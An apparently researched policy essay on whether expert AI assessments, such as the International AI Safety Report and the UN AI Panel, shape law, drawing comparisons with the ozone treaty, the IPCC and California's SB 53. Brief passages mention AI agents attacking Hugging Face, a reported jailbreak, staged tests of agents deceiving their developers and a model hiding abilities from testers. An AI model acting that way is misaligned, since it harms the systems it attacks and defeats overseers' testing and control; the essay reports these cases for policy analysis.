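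Scientific assessments showed governments how far they needed to cut CFCs, but other factors made that advice much easier to follow. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, could sell replacements. The United States, where DuPont was based, pushed for controls. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that didn't join.

### Climate reports and rising emissions

The IPCC finished its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later. It completed its fifth in 2014, a year before the Paris Agreement. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes all six IPCC assessments as closely tied to high-level climate policy. Yet by the IPCC's figures, the world emitted about 54% more greenhouse gases in 2019 than in 1990.

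Emissions might have risen even more without the reports, but the increase still suggests that scientists can help produce an agreement without getting the result they hoped for. Haas's theory explains this fairly well. Climate scientists agreed on the main causes, but cutting emissions would hurt fossil fuel producers and many of their customers, including in some of the most powerful countries. Governments also set their own targets under the Paris Agreement, whereas the ozone treaty gave them binding limits.

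Some reports have also had a clear, direct influence on policy. In 2018 the IPCC published a special report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. The UK government then asked its official climate advisers whether to change its target, and in 2019 it wrote net-zero emissions by 2050 into law. France did the same, according to Impakter's *Why UN climate science must keep shaping global climate policy*. The article cites a count in which net-zero pledges covered 88% of global emissions, but adds that no country was on track for 1.5°C. So "net zero" changed how governments talk about climate change, which Weiss would have called conceptual use. Where a government made the pledge without policies to meet it, that was closer to symbolic use.

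### Two attempts to measure the effect

In 2022 the IPCC reported that global emissions would have to peak by 2025 to keep warming to 1.5°C, and newspapers across the political spectrum covered the finding. Kenny and Geese (2025), in *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*, tested whether the message had reached politicians. In September and October 2023, they surveyed a representative sample of 100 British MPs and asked them to pick the deadline from six dates between 2025 and 2050.

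Only 14.9% of the MPs chose 2025, the correct answer, which is below the roughly 17% expected from random guessing. Another 31% chose 2040 or later. Labour MPs did better than Conservatives, with 27% answering correctly compared with 9%. In a separate survey of 2,002 members of the British public, 14.2% answered correctly, about the same share as among MPs.

This was one question in one country, and the MPs may have known other things that mattered more. Kenny and Geese also measured knowledge rather than votes. Parliament had passed the net-zero law four years earlier, on the advice of specialists who had read the IPCC's work closely. A report can apparently shape a law even if few legislators remember its contents, as long as their advisers do.

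Bornmann and colleagues searched Overton, a database of documents written for or by policymakers, and found 10,846 on climate change. According to the preprint of their study, the number of these documents peaked around the Copenhagen summit in 2009 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. Think tanks and international organisations published a larger share of the climate documents than of the whole database, and governments published a smaller share. An earlier study found that policy documents had cited only 1.2% of 191,276 climate papers, although that was more than twice the rate for research in general. Review papers were more likely to be cited than other articles, which supports the idea that officials prefer a synthesis to single studies.

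The researchers propose that influence usually passes from scientific assessments to short briefs, then to government reports, and finally to laws. This fits the British case, but they did not trace individual findings through these steps. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because an official may cite a report without having read it or use one without citing it. The peaks could just mean that everyone writes more when a summit is near.

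### A weaker record on biodiversity

IPBES, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, has had less visible effect on governments. They set it up in 2012, after adopting 20 global targets for 2020, none of which they fully met. In 2019 its experts warned that about a million species faced extinction. Governments cited that assessment in the new framework they agreed in 2022, which includes a target to protect 30% of land and sea by 2030. But campaigners and a coalition of governments had also promoted that target, so it's hard to tell how much IPBES contributed.

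Citations don't settle whether a report changes policy either. *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* reports a search of Overton for that index, which tracks the size of animal populations. The search found 513 documents since 2015, 171 of them written by governments. The number peaked in 2019, when countries were preparing to negotiate the new biodiversity framework. As with climate change, interest seems to rise around international negotiations.

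IPBES's subject is probably a large part of the problem. Farming, fishing, mining and construction destroy habitats, and no single replacement would work for all of them. Velasco and colleagues add that IPBES has to deal with politically sensitive matters such as land rights, which makes agreement harder. IPBES could achieve less than the ozone panels even if its experts did everything right.

### How AI compares with ozone

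The ozone case is the most encouraging precedent for the AI bodies, but AI shares few of the conditions that helped:

| Condition | Ozone | AI | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A small number of chemical companies | A small number of companies at the frontier, many more behind them | Partly |
| Good substitutes | Other chemicals did the same jobs | Nothing replaces general-purpose AI, but safer practices can replace risky ones | Partly |
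| Easy to measure | Instruments track the chemicals and the ozone | Tests date quickly, and companies hold much of the data | No |
| Low military value | A few uses, such as fire extinguishers in aircraft | High | No |
| Slow change | CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere | New models every few months | No |

AI seems to resemble the ozone case most closely in its small number of producers, since governments could negotiate with a few frontier companies much as they did with DuPont and its rivals. But this advantage may not last. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that only a few companies can afford to train today would cost about 1% as much in four years. Rules for the leading companies would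 then no longer cover everyone who could build such a model.

Substitutes made the ozone treaty easier to accept, since people could give up CFCs and keep their refrigerators. No government could ban general-purpose AI and offer its citizens something equivalent. But a government could stop a company from testing hacking agents without proper monitoring, and the company could continue with better controls. The ozone precedent is therefore more useful for rules about particular practices than for a ban on the technology.

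Bommasani points out that researchers have very little data even on what people use AI models for. The ozone case also shows that governments have to keep paying for good measurements. WMO has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

Military and economic rivalry is probably the biggest obstacle. Ho and colleagues expected the geopolitical benefits of AI to make states reluctant to regulate it, and thought a scientific commission would have to resist attempts to politicise its work. Bommasani contrasts Vice President Kamala Harris, who called for attention to the full range of AI risks at the 2023 summit, with Vice President J.D. Vance, who said in Paris in 2025, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". The United States later voted against appointing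 the UN Panel's members. In the 1980s the strongest power sided with the scientists, which matters a great deal in Haas's theory.

AI experts are also more divided than ozone scientists were by 1990, for example over loss of control, and the UN Panel's members come from very different fields. The Panel is not a single epistemic community by Haas's definition, because its members don't share a policy aim. Still, governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists knew what had caused the ozone hole, so a government that waits for AI researchers to agree on everything is asking for more certainty than the ozone negotiators had.

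A review every four years suited chemicals that stay in the air for decades, but it would be much too slow for AI.

The AI bodies also lack a treaty like the Montreal Protocol, which requires governments to review their rules after each assessment. The UN Panel presents its findings to the Global Dialogue, which has no rules to review. For now, the Panel may have more influence on existing laws that officials can update. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission change the computing threshold for systemic risk. A well-supported finding that the threshold was too high or too low would give the Commission a reason to change it.

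## Have the AI reports changed policy so far?

Governments have often mentioned the Safety Report and the UN Panel, but neither has clearly led to a law or binding rule. The strongest case of expert advice shaping AI policy comes from California, where a group of academics advised the governor in 2025. Unlike the two international bodies, that group could suggest principles for new laws.

People mean different things by "influence", so it helps to separate four steps, from the weakest to the strongest:

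1. Mention: an official document or meeting refers to the report.
2. Borrowed terms: officials or lawmakers use its definitions, categories or wording.
3. Credit: someone who made a decision says publicly that the report influenced it.
4. Dependence: the policy, or an important part of it, would probably not exist without the report.

Anyone can check the first two steps by comparing documents. Credit is less reliable, because politicians like to say that experts support what they have done. Researchers in Weiss's tradition would call this symbolic use. Judging dependence means estimating what would have happened without the report. The best evidence for it is a draft that changed soon after a report came out, and the best evidence against it is a similar place that adopted the same policy without one. All four steps can miss quiet influence, such as an adviser who reads a report and changes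 a minister's mind.

| Report | Where it might have had influence | Highest step with clear evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | Seoul summit texts, May 2024 | Mention |
| Safety Report | Paris summit statement, February 2025 | None |
| Safety Report | EU code of practice, July 2025 | None; most of the shared ideas are older |
| Safety Report | Briefing paper for California's legislators, September 2025 | Borrowed terms |
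| UN Panel | Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Mention |
| UN Panel | Security Council meeting, September 2026 | Mention, through Bengio's briefing |
| Report by the California governor's experts | SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, September 2025 | Credit, and perhaps dependence for some provisions |

### The Safety Report at three summits

The strongest official endorsement of the Safety Report came only days after its interim edition. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the leaders of the EU and ten countries, including the United States, said they intended to use assessments such as the Safety Report "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU wrote only that they "note" the interim report and look forward to the final one. Both texts appear in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul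 Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The leaders made a promise about future policies. Officials usually negotiate summit texts for weeks, so they probably had little time to use the report's findings in these texts. The ministers also had a more specific plan to work out at what point the risks from a frontier model would become severe. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris, and a scientific assessment could have helped with that.

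The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, issued in Paris in February 2025, contains no such proposals. Its signatories commended the earlier summits for their work on safety but did not name the Safety Report, although its first full edition had come out about two weeks before. They also reaffirmed their commitment to the UN Panel, which had not yet been set up.

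The report was still part of the summit. The same Australian department's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* places it in a "Trust in AI" track, along with the network of testing institutes. techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* lists its publication as one of the summit's four key developments. But a government could take part in the summit without agreeing to act on the report's findings.

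According to a commentary on eTrade for all, the Paris signatories merely "noted" the voluntary safety commitments that companies had made in Seoul, wording that falls just short of ignoring them. If that's right, the ministers in Seoul hadn't given the interim report much support either.

The United States and the UK refused to sign the Paris statement, the main agreement at the summit for which Bengio's team had prepared the Safety Report. The UK refused even though its government pays for the report. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, a British spokesperson complained that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance".

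Two weeks before the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced that the second edition would "inform discussions" there. This forecast in a press release doesn't show what any government did with the findings.

### The EU's code and an Australian summary

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Safety Report of January 2025 covers many of the same risks, so the code appears to have borrowed terms from it.

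The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, two months before the interim Safety Report came out. The Act's introductory text already mentioned weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control, so the report is unlikely to be the source of these concerns in EU policy. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, was also one of the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so his ideas could have reached the code without the report. If the report did help, it probably gave the drafters a convenient summary of research that many of them already knew.

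Governments have also summarised the Safety Report for their own citizens. The Australian department's page *International AI safety report 2026* describes the findings, names the Australians who contributed, and adds that the uncertainty about future AI shows a need for better risk management. That remark is close to a policy conclusion, but the page doesn't announce a policy, so it counts as a mention.

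### The UN Panel at the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly had arranged for the UN Panel to present its report at the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, so governments there could hardly avoid mentioning the Panel. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, delegations came from 163 countries, and more than 60 ministers took part. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave the Panel a one-hour slot right after the opening ceremony.

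The Panel's co-chairs had high hopes for the meeting. At the press briefing on 1 July, reporters asked several times why the Panel had not recommended any policies, such as an international body to check new models before release. "The prescribing happens next week in Geneva," Maria Ressa replied, according to a United Nations transcript. Bengio said that recommending policies would politicise the Panel's work and make it harder to provide scientific evidence.

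The meeting in Geneva did not prescribe much. The diplomats who chaired it, from El Salvador and Estonia, afterwards described four areas of "emerging convergence", which appear in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise, but countries have to weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
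- Human rights matter throughout the life of an AI system, especially the protection of children.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Some of this resembles the Panel's report. According to Fudan University's summary, for example, the Panel sees the AI divide as a matter of whether a country can influence the technology and its rules, as well as whether it has the tools. But governments were making that point before they saw the report. Bengio told reporters that when he and Ressa met the General Assembly on 19 June, member states asked many questions about the divide, sovereignty and the concentration of power.

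The four areas omit two of the Panel's strongest findings, which are that nobody can guarantee AI agents will follow instructions and that safety testing depends largely on developers' goodwill. Governments seem to have agreed most readily with the parts of the report that matched what they already wanted. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the report changed anyone's mind, though it may still help poorer countries, which can now cite 40 scientists when they ask for computing power or training.

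Governments can also agree on AI without the Panel's help, as the G7 countries did at their summit in June, before the Panel's first report came out. They made commitments on child safety, including chatbots that adapt their language for children and joint measures against AI-generated abuse material, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

The Security Council meeting in September was a similar case. Bengio briefed the Council, but the Hugging Face break-in is enough to explain why governments wanted a meeting.

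### California's expert group and SB 53

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to take safety precautions and hire outside auditors, and would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe, but objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

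Newsom then asked three experts to fill the gap: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their team published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. It does not argue for or against any bill, but it offers lawmakers eight principles and supports measures such as public disclosure and incident reporting. Neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel is supposed to make such recommendations.

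According to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*, Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025, and the state Senate passed it on 28 May, three weeks before the final report. At that stage the bill consisted mainly of whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. In July, after the report came out, Wiener added requirements to publish safety information and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

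The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses some of the experts' own wording. Its opening findings state that the governor's group "has recommended sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence". Five more findings closely follow the group's principles, and one of them, on building a transparent "evidence environment", repeats a whole sentence word for word.

However, findings at the start of a law explain its purpose and do not create any duties. The rules themselves follow the experts less closely:

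| Subject | What the experts suggested | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies should publish information about risks, safeguards and tests | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
| Whistleblowers | Clear legal protection | Protection for employees who work on serious safety risks, but not for contractors |
| Incidents | Developers have to report them, and users may | Developers must report within 15 days, and members of the public may report too |
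| Outside evaluation | Independent assessment, with legal protection for the evaluators | Large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but don't have to hire an auditor |
| Which companies to cover | Officials should be able to change both the thresholds and what they measure | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million; only the legislature can change this |

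The biggest difference is on outside evaluation. The experts called independent risk assessments essential, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). One of the experts' principles lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and information sharing as key ways to increase transparency. The legislature copied that sentence into its findings but left out "third-party evaluations".

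This was probably deliberate. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators, lists this requirement among the parts that lawmakers dropped "to address opposition concerns". They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some incident types to those that cause actual harm.

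The narrower definition could exclude attacks like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in 2026. That attack injured no one, and the known damage was far below the law's threshold of $1 billion, so a similar attack would be reportable only if it fell under a separate clause about models that deceive their own developers. Bommasani and colleagues wanted incident reports so that officials could learn about harms as they arise, and officials would learn less if the law missed such cases.

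### Would California have passed the law anyway?

SB 53 clearly reaches the third step. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), describes the law as building on the report's recommendations. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener also presented the bill as a way to carry them out. The three leaders of the expert group were slightly more reserved, saying the law "moves us towards" their principles. The Assembly committee's staff wrote in one place that the bill "seeks to implement" the recommendations and, more accurately, in another that it incorporates "some" of them.

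It is harder to tell whether the law depended on the report. The best evidence that it did is the order of events. Newsom vetoed one bill because he thought it lacked an empirical basis, commissioned the report, and signed a different bill after the report appeared. Wiener's July additions also came soon after the report and closely followed its content.

But Wiener had other sources too. SB 1047 already contained whistleblower protections, a public computing cluster and the same computing threshold, and it would have made companies' safety records public in redacted form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says that SB 53 mirrors a bill that New York's legislature had approved. Bommasani and colleagues themselves mention that lawmakers in New York and Illinois were considering bills that would require companies to publish safety protocols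 and undergo annual audits, so those lawmakers had the idea without the Californian report.

SB 53 was also much easier to pass because some of the companies it covers were already doing most of what it requires. At the time of the Seoul summit, leading developers promised to publish frameworks for managing serious risks, and several did. Wiener's office described SB 53 as codifying companies' voluntary commitments, and Anthropic supported the bill.

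California would probably have passed some law on frontier AI within a few years, with or without the report. The report seems to have brought it forward and changed its approach. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls the law a pared-down successor to SB 1047. SB 1047 would have banned dangerous releases, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to explain what they do about danger. This fits the experts' motto of "trust but verify", although the law relies more on trust because it doesn't require audits. Their advice may have helped produce a law that was weaker than Wiener first wanted but that the governor was willing to sign.

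The group also had advantages that an international body lacks. A governor with a decision to make had asked it a question, and it answered while a bill was moving through the legislature. It could suggest measures that suited one state. These are close to the rare conditions under which Weiss expected research to change a decision directly. The case therefore shows that expert advice on AI can shape a law quickly, but it is weaker evidence about the influence of a report that has to avoid recommendations and serve every government at once.

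The Safety Report played a small part in California. Bengio was one of 24 people who reviewed the draft of the experts' report, and Bommasani and colleagues took their definition of artificial general intelligence from the Safety Report. The Assembly committee's staff used the same definition, organised the risks of frontier models into the Safety Report's three categories, and quoted its description of the evidence dilemma at length. They wrote this for a hearing held the day before the Assembly passed the bill. The Safety Report helped explain the problem to legislators, but there is no sign that it determined their response.

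The OECD has arguably influenced the wording of SB 53 more clearly. The law defines an AI model as a machine-based system that varies in autonomy and infers, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to generate outputs. This is very close to the OECD's revised definition of 2023. Borrowed terms can therefore last for years and end up in laws that the people who wrote them had nothing to do with, which is one reason to take arguments about the UN Panel's own definition seriously.

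### Why the United States opposed the UN Panel

The clearest evidence against the two international bodies' influence on policy is that the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, has moved away from both. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution creating the UN Panel without a vote, though the United States could have asked for one. Six months later, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, and only Paraguay joined it.

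The vote was 117 to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote. The United States lost heavily, but only about 60% of governments actively supported the Panel.

Lauren Lovelace, who spoke for the United States, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should not dictate AI governance, and that the United States would work with like-minded countries instead. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that she urged the UN to return to "core missions" such as peace and security, and to stop trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

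The last complaint is wrong if taken literally, because the Panel cannot regulate anything. Guterres welcomed the vote and said the Panel's purpose was to give every country, whatever its technological capacity, the scientific insight to take part "on an equal footing". Ressa later argued that the Panel's report was usable in both Washington and Beijing because the Panel refused to prescribe policies.

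A more reasonable version of the American worry is that other people will use the Panel's findings to justify rules. California's legislators did something like this with their own experts' report, and Guterres gave the worry some support when he launched the Panel's report in July. He told reporters that governments and the public would lose influence over the outcome if AI kept advancing without common rules, and that his message to governments was "do not wait". In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he described the report as independent science. The report can be independent even if Guterres wants common rules, but an American official could easily conclude that the UN wanted the science as a step towards regulation.

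The US government also withdrew its support from the Safety Report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) had nominees from 29 nations on its Expert Advisory Panel, one fewer than the previous edition. Bengio has said the United States commented on earlier versions but declined to back the final one. It is unclear whether officials disliked the content or were leaving international agreements in general, as they had recently done with the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization.

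Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, who retired from the University of Colorado, sit on the UN Panel, so it still has links to American science without official US support. The lack of support matters more for whether the findings are acted on. Ressa said at the July briefing that American institutions produced 59 of 2025's notable AI models, compared with 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. If the US government ignores a finding about frontier models, other countries can act on it only through their own markets or by persuading the companies directly.

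In June 2026, before the first report came out, Oweke warned that scientific bodies lose authority if they don't balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. The American vote shows how hard this is for the Panel. Being a UN body with members from every region gave it legitimacy with most countries, but the United States objected to this.

### Incidents, elections and lobbying

Other forces, most obviously incidents, explain many recent decisions better than the reports do. The attack on Hugging Face prompted responses from Congress, California, the European Commission and the Security Council, and the bill in Congress came two months before the UN Panel's brief. The US order against two Anthropic models in June also seems to have been a reaction to the reported jailbreak.

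The White House accord of September 2026 is harder to attribute, but the UN Panel is an unlikely source unless someone involved says otherwise. President Trump and several AI companies signed the accord as a set of voluntary commitments, and Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors. The Panel had criticised the lack of independent assessment in July, so the timing allows for some influence. But Wiener had proposed compulsory audits in California two years earlier, and the administration that negotiated the accord had opposed the Panel from the day its members were appointed.

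Elections explain much of the change in the American position. President Biden's government joined the leaders in Seoul who promised to use the Safety Report, and President Trump's refused to sign in Paris nine months later. No scientific finding made between the two meetings would account for that. But the change of president doesn't explain everything, because Trump's administration let the UN resolution pass in August 2025 and then voted against the Panel's members the following February.

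Lobbying probably had more effect on the details. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* explains SB 53 this way in its headline, and the list of cuts supports that explanation. The governor's experts had argued for independent assessment, but business groups opposed the bill, and the audits were removed. Campaign groups also applied pressure by sponsoring the bill, and a coalition of more than 20 organisations urged Newsom to support it.

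None of these explanations rules out a role for the reports. An incident can convince a government to act without showing it what to do, and officials then tend to use whatever ideas are available. The Californian experts had ideas ready when Wiener needed to rewrite a vetoed bill. The Safety Report and the UN Panel also describe possible measures, such as incident reporting, but many think tanks, companies and earlier bills do too, so it is hard to tell whose version an official used.

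It is also early to judge the UN Panel, which published its first report only five months ago. Britain passed its net-zero law, one of the IPCC's clearest successes, about eight months after the report that prompted it, when the IPCC was already 30 years old. The Safety Report has had more time, but none of the cases here shows a government changing a rule because of it, two and a half years after leaders in Seoul promised to let it guide their policies.

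## Should they be given more power?

There is a good case for giving the UN Panel and the Safety Report's writers better access to companies' evidence, and for requiring governments to respond publicly to their findings. The case for letting them decide which AI models companies may release is much weaker. Experts who also make such decisions lose some of their credibility as judges of the evidence, and the tests they would have to rely on are still poor.

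The question became more pressing on 23 November 2026, when Guterres used a summit on AI safety in Barbados to call for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He urged governments to develop it within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported that the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation of advanced models.

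Guterres did not say who would provide the oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that the UN Panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from, and he spoke separately about oversight and holding companies to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He seems to see the Panel as a source of evidence for the framework rather than its enforcer. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to persuade governments to agree. The deadline falls about two months after the start of the General Assembly session that may review the Panel's mandate, so governments could consider both questions together.

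### Five proposals, from mildest to strongest

The smallest change would be to let the experts recommend policy. The California governor's experts did this, and so did the UN's High-Level Advisory Body when it proposed the Panel. To let the Panel do the same, the General Assembly would only have to drop the word "non-prescriptive" from its terms of reference. But Bengio worries that this could politicise the Panel, and its recommendations would probably add little, because governments already get plenty of them from think tanks, companies and campaign groups.

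A right to information would be more useful. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) argued that governments should require companies to report incidents in which AI causes harm. Guterres also wants more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The UN can't compel companies to hand over information, so national laws would have to. California already collects incident reports under SB 53, and from 2027 its emergency services office must publish an anonymised summary each year. Governments that collect such reports could agree to show the Panel fuller versions in confidence.

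Experts would need more than incident reports. Jackson and colleagues list other sources for keeping estimates of AI risk up to date, such as intelligence on attackers and companies' logs of how people use their models. They add that monitoring depends on who can see this information and who has the mandate and resources to act on it.

Some researchers want to tie the experts more closely to governments. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who recommended involving policymakers in the UN Panel's work, as the IPCC does. A plenary of governments could choose the questions and approve the summary, perhaps by the two-thirds vote that Morse and colleagues proposed. Governments would then have more difficulty disowning the findings, but they could also weaken them more easily, as with the IPCC's summaries. Ho and colleagues thought this danger was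 greater for AI than for the climate, because AI lacks an equally robust scientific discipline to protect against political interests.

A treaty could give expert findings legal consequences. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty covering models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. National testing institutes would examine each model during its development, including its inner workings. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the countries in the treaty would have to make sure the developer paused. Each government would enforce the pause on its own territory, although international inspectors might help reduce suspicion between countries. Both the United States and China would need to join, and the treaty would ideally cover military models too.

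In this design, the testing institutes, rather than a group that reviews published research, trigger the pause. A milder treaty could give the UN Panel a similar role, for example by requiring governments to meet within three months if the Panel reports a serious new danger. As with the ozone treaty, governments would have to reconsider their rules but would still choose the outcome.

The strongest proposals would set up an international authority alongside the scientific body. Ho and colleagues, who included Bengio and researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described two separate organisations in 2023. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, and an Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries adopt them, and possibly monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from self-reporting by countries to inspections of large data centres. Countries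 could also refuse to import AI from places the organisation had not certified. Ho and colleagues warned that agreement gets harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

Their organisation would not necessarily have power over the release of models. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed go much further. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, for instance, would ban the training of any model with more than 2.5 × 10^25 calculations. This limit is a quarter of the threshold in California's SB 53, so the treaty would ban every model that SB 53 covers.

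At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley supported giving this power to individual countries instead. She agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said it had to be a condition of the sale. This would need no treaty, but a small country by itself might struggle to get such terms from a large company. A kill switch also wouldn't protect the country from an AI agent run elsewhere.

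### The case for keeping assessment apart from decisions

An expert who can stop a product has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and this depends on values as well as evidence. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) contains the best-known statement of the difference between assessing a risk and deciding whether to accept it. The US Congress requested the study after disputes over substances such as saccharin, asbestos and the formaldehyde in home insulation.

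The council's committee of 14 separated risk assessment, which means estimating the harm that something could do, from risk management, which means deciding what to do about it. To assess a chemical, scientists ask whether it can cause a disease, how the danger changes with the dose, and how much of it people are exposed to, then combine the answers into an overall estimate. For example, scientists can estimate how many extra cancers formaldehyde insulation might cause, but a decision to ban it also depends on what the alternatives cost and how much risk the public will accept.

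The committee advised against putting assessment and management in separate organisations, though people sometimes cite it in support of doing so. It wanted agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to go on doing both tasks, with officials keeping the two distinct in their reasoning. In a covering letter, the council's chairman, Frank Press, wrote that the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganising the agencies would not solve.

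The committee also recognised that assessors must make some judgements that science doesn't settle. For instance, they might have to decide how to use the effects of high doses on rats to estimate the effects of low doses on people. The UN Panel must similarly decide how much weight to give to staged tests in which an AI agent deceives its developers. An expert body's findings therefore still depend partly on values, even if it has no power to regulate.

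The European Union separated the organisations too. It set up the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002, after the "mad cow disease" crisis damaged public trust in official advice on food. EFSA assesses risks, while the Commission and the member states decide what to do about them. In 2021, for example, EFSA concluded that titanium dioxide, a white colouring, could no longer be considered safe as a food additive, because its scientists could not rule out damage to DNA. The Commission banned it from food the following year. The Commission must take EFSA's opinions into account, but it may also consider other factors, such as the cost of a ban.

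For AI, the main advantage of separating assessment from regulation is credibility. The United States voted against the UN Panel's members partly because it feared that the UN would try to regulate AI. If the Panel could stop an American company from releasing a model, that fear would be justified, and some governments that now support the Panel might turn against it too.

Experts can also be more candid when what they write has no automatic consequences. Suppose a panel sees weak early signs that a model can hide its abilities from testers. If the panel can only report, it can publish this right away and explain that the evidence is thin. But if publishing would halt a product worth billions of dollars, some members would want to wait for stronger evidence, and others who wanted a pause might exaggerate the evidence they had.

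More power would also attract more lobbying, and governments would compete harder for the Panel's 40 seats. A government that now nominates a respected professor might prefer a loyal official if the seat came with a vote on a rival country's models.

### The case for giving them more

Separating EFSA from the regulator works partly because the regulator has to respond to its opinions. A company can't sell a new food additive in the EU without authorisation, so once EFSA delivers its opinion, the Commission has to decide whether to authorise the additive. The Global Dialogue doesn't have to decide anything about the UN Panel's findings, so governments can pick the ones they like, as they seem to have done in July 2026.

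EFSA also has much better access to evidence than scientists who assess AI, who mostly depend on what companies choose to share, as METR did after the Hugging Face break-in. Companies that want approval have to submit their studies to EFSA. Since 2021, they have also had to notify EFSA when they commission a study, which makes it harder to leave out the ones that go badly.

Press's point about incomplete data is a weaker argument against change for AI than it was for chemicals in 1983. Much of the missing evidence on chemicals did not exist, because nobody had done the studies. AI companies already hold much of the missing evidence on their models, including test results and incident records. A legal right to see that evidence would therefore help in a way that reorganising American agencies would not have.

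These are strong arguments for access and for some kind of official response. They do much less to support giving a panel release power, which raises a problem that better access alone would not solve. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's view that tests cannot currently provide confident assurance that a system is "safe". With tests this poor, the outcome would often depend on who has to prove their case:

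- Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues discuss, want developers to show that a model is safe. They admit that developers can't yet explain how their systems reach conclusions, so a strict version of this rule might block nearly every advanced model.
- Luca Righetti, another researcher they cite, assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous. A model that answers biology questions well can't necessarily help a beginner make a weapon, so a strict version of this rule might block almost nothing. Righetti suggests designing tests that would settle the matter, such as a randomised trial of whether beginners could do it with a model's help.

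The choice between these rules depends mostly on how society weighs a delayed benefit against a possible catastrophe. Scholefield and colleagues would leave much of that choice to the testing institutes, which would set the computing threshold, run the tests and decide whether a risk was "unacceptable". That combines the two tasks that the 1983 committee wanted officials to keep distinct. Elected governments could at least define in advance what counts as unacceptable, and leave the institutes to judge whether a model meets the definition.

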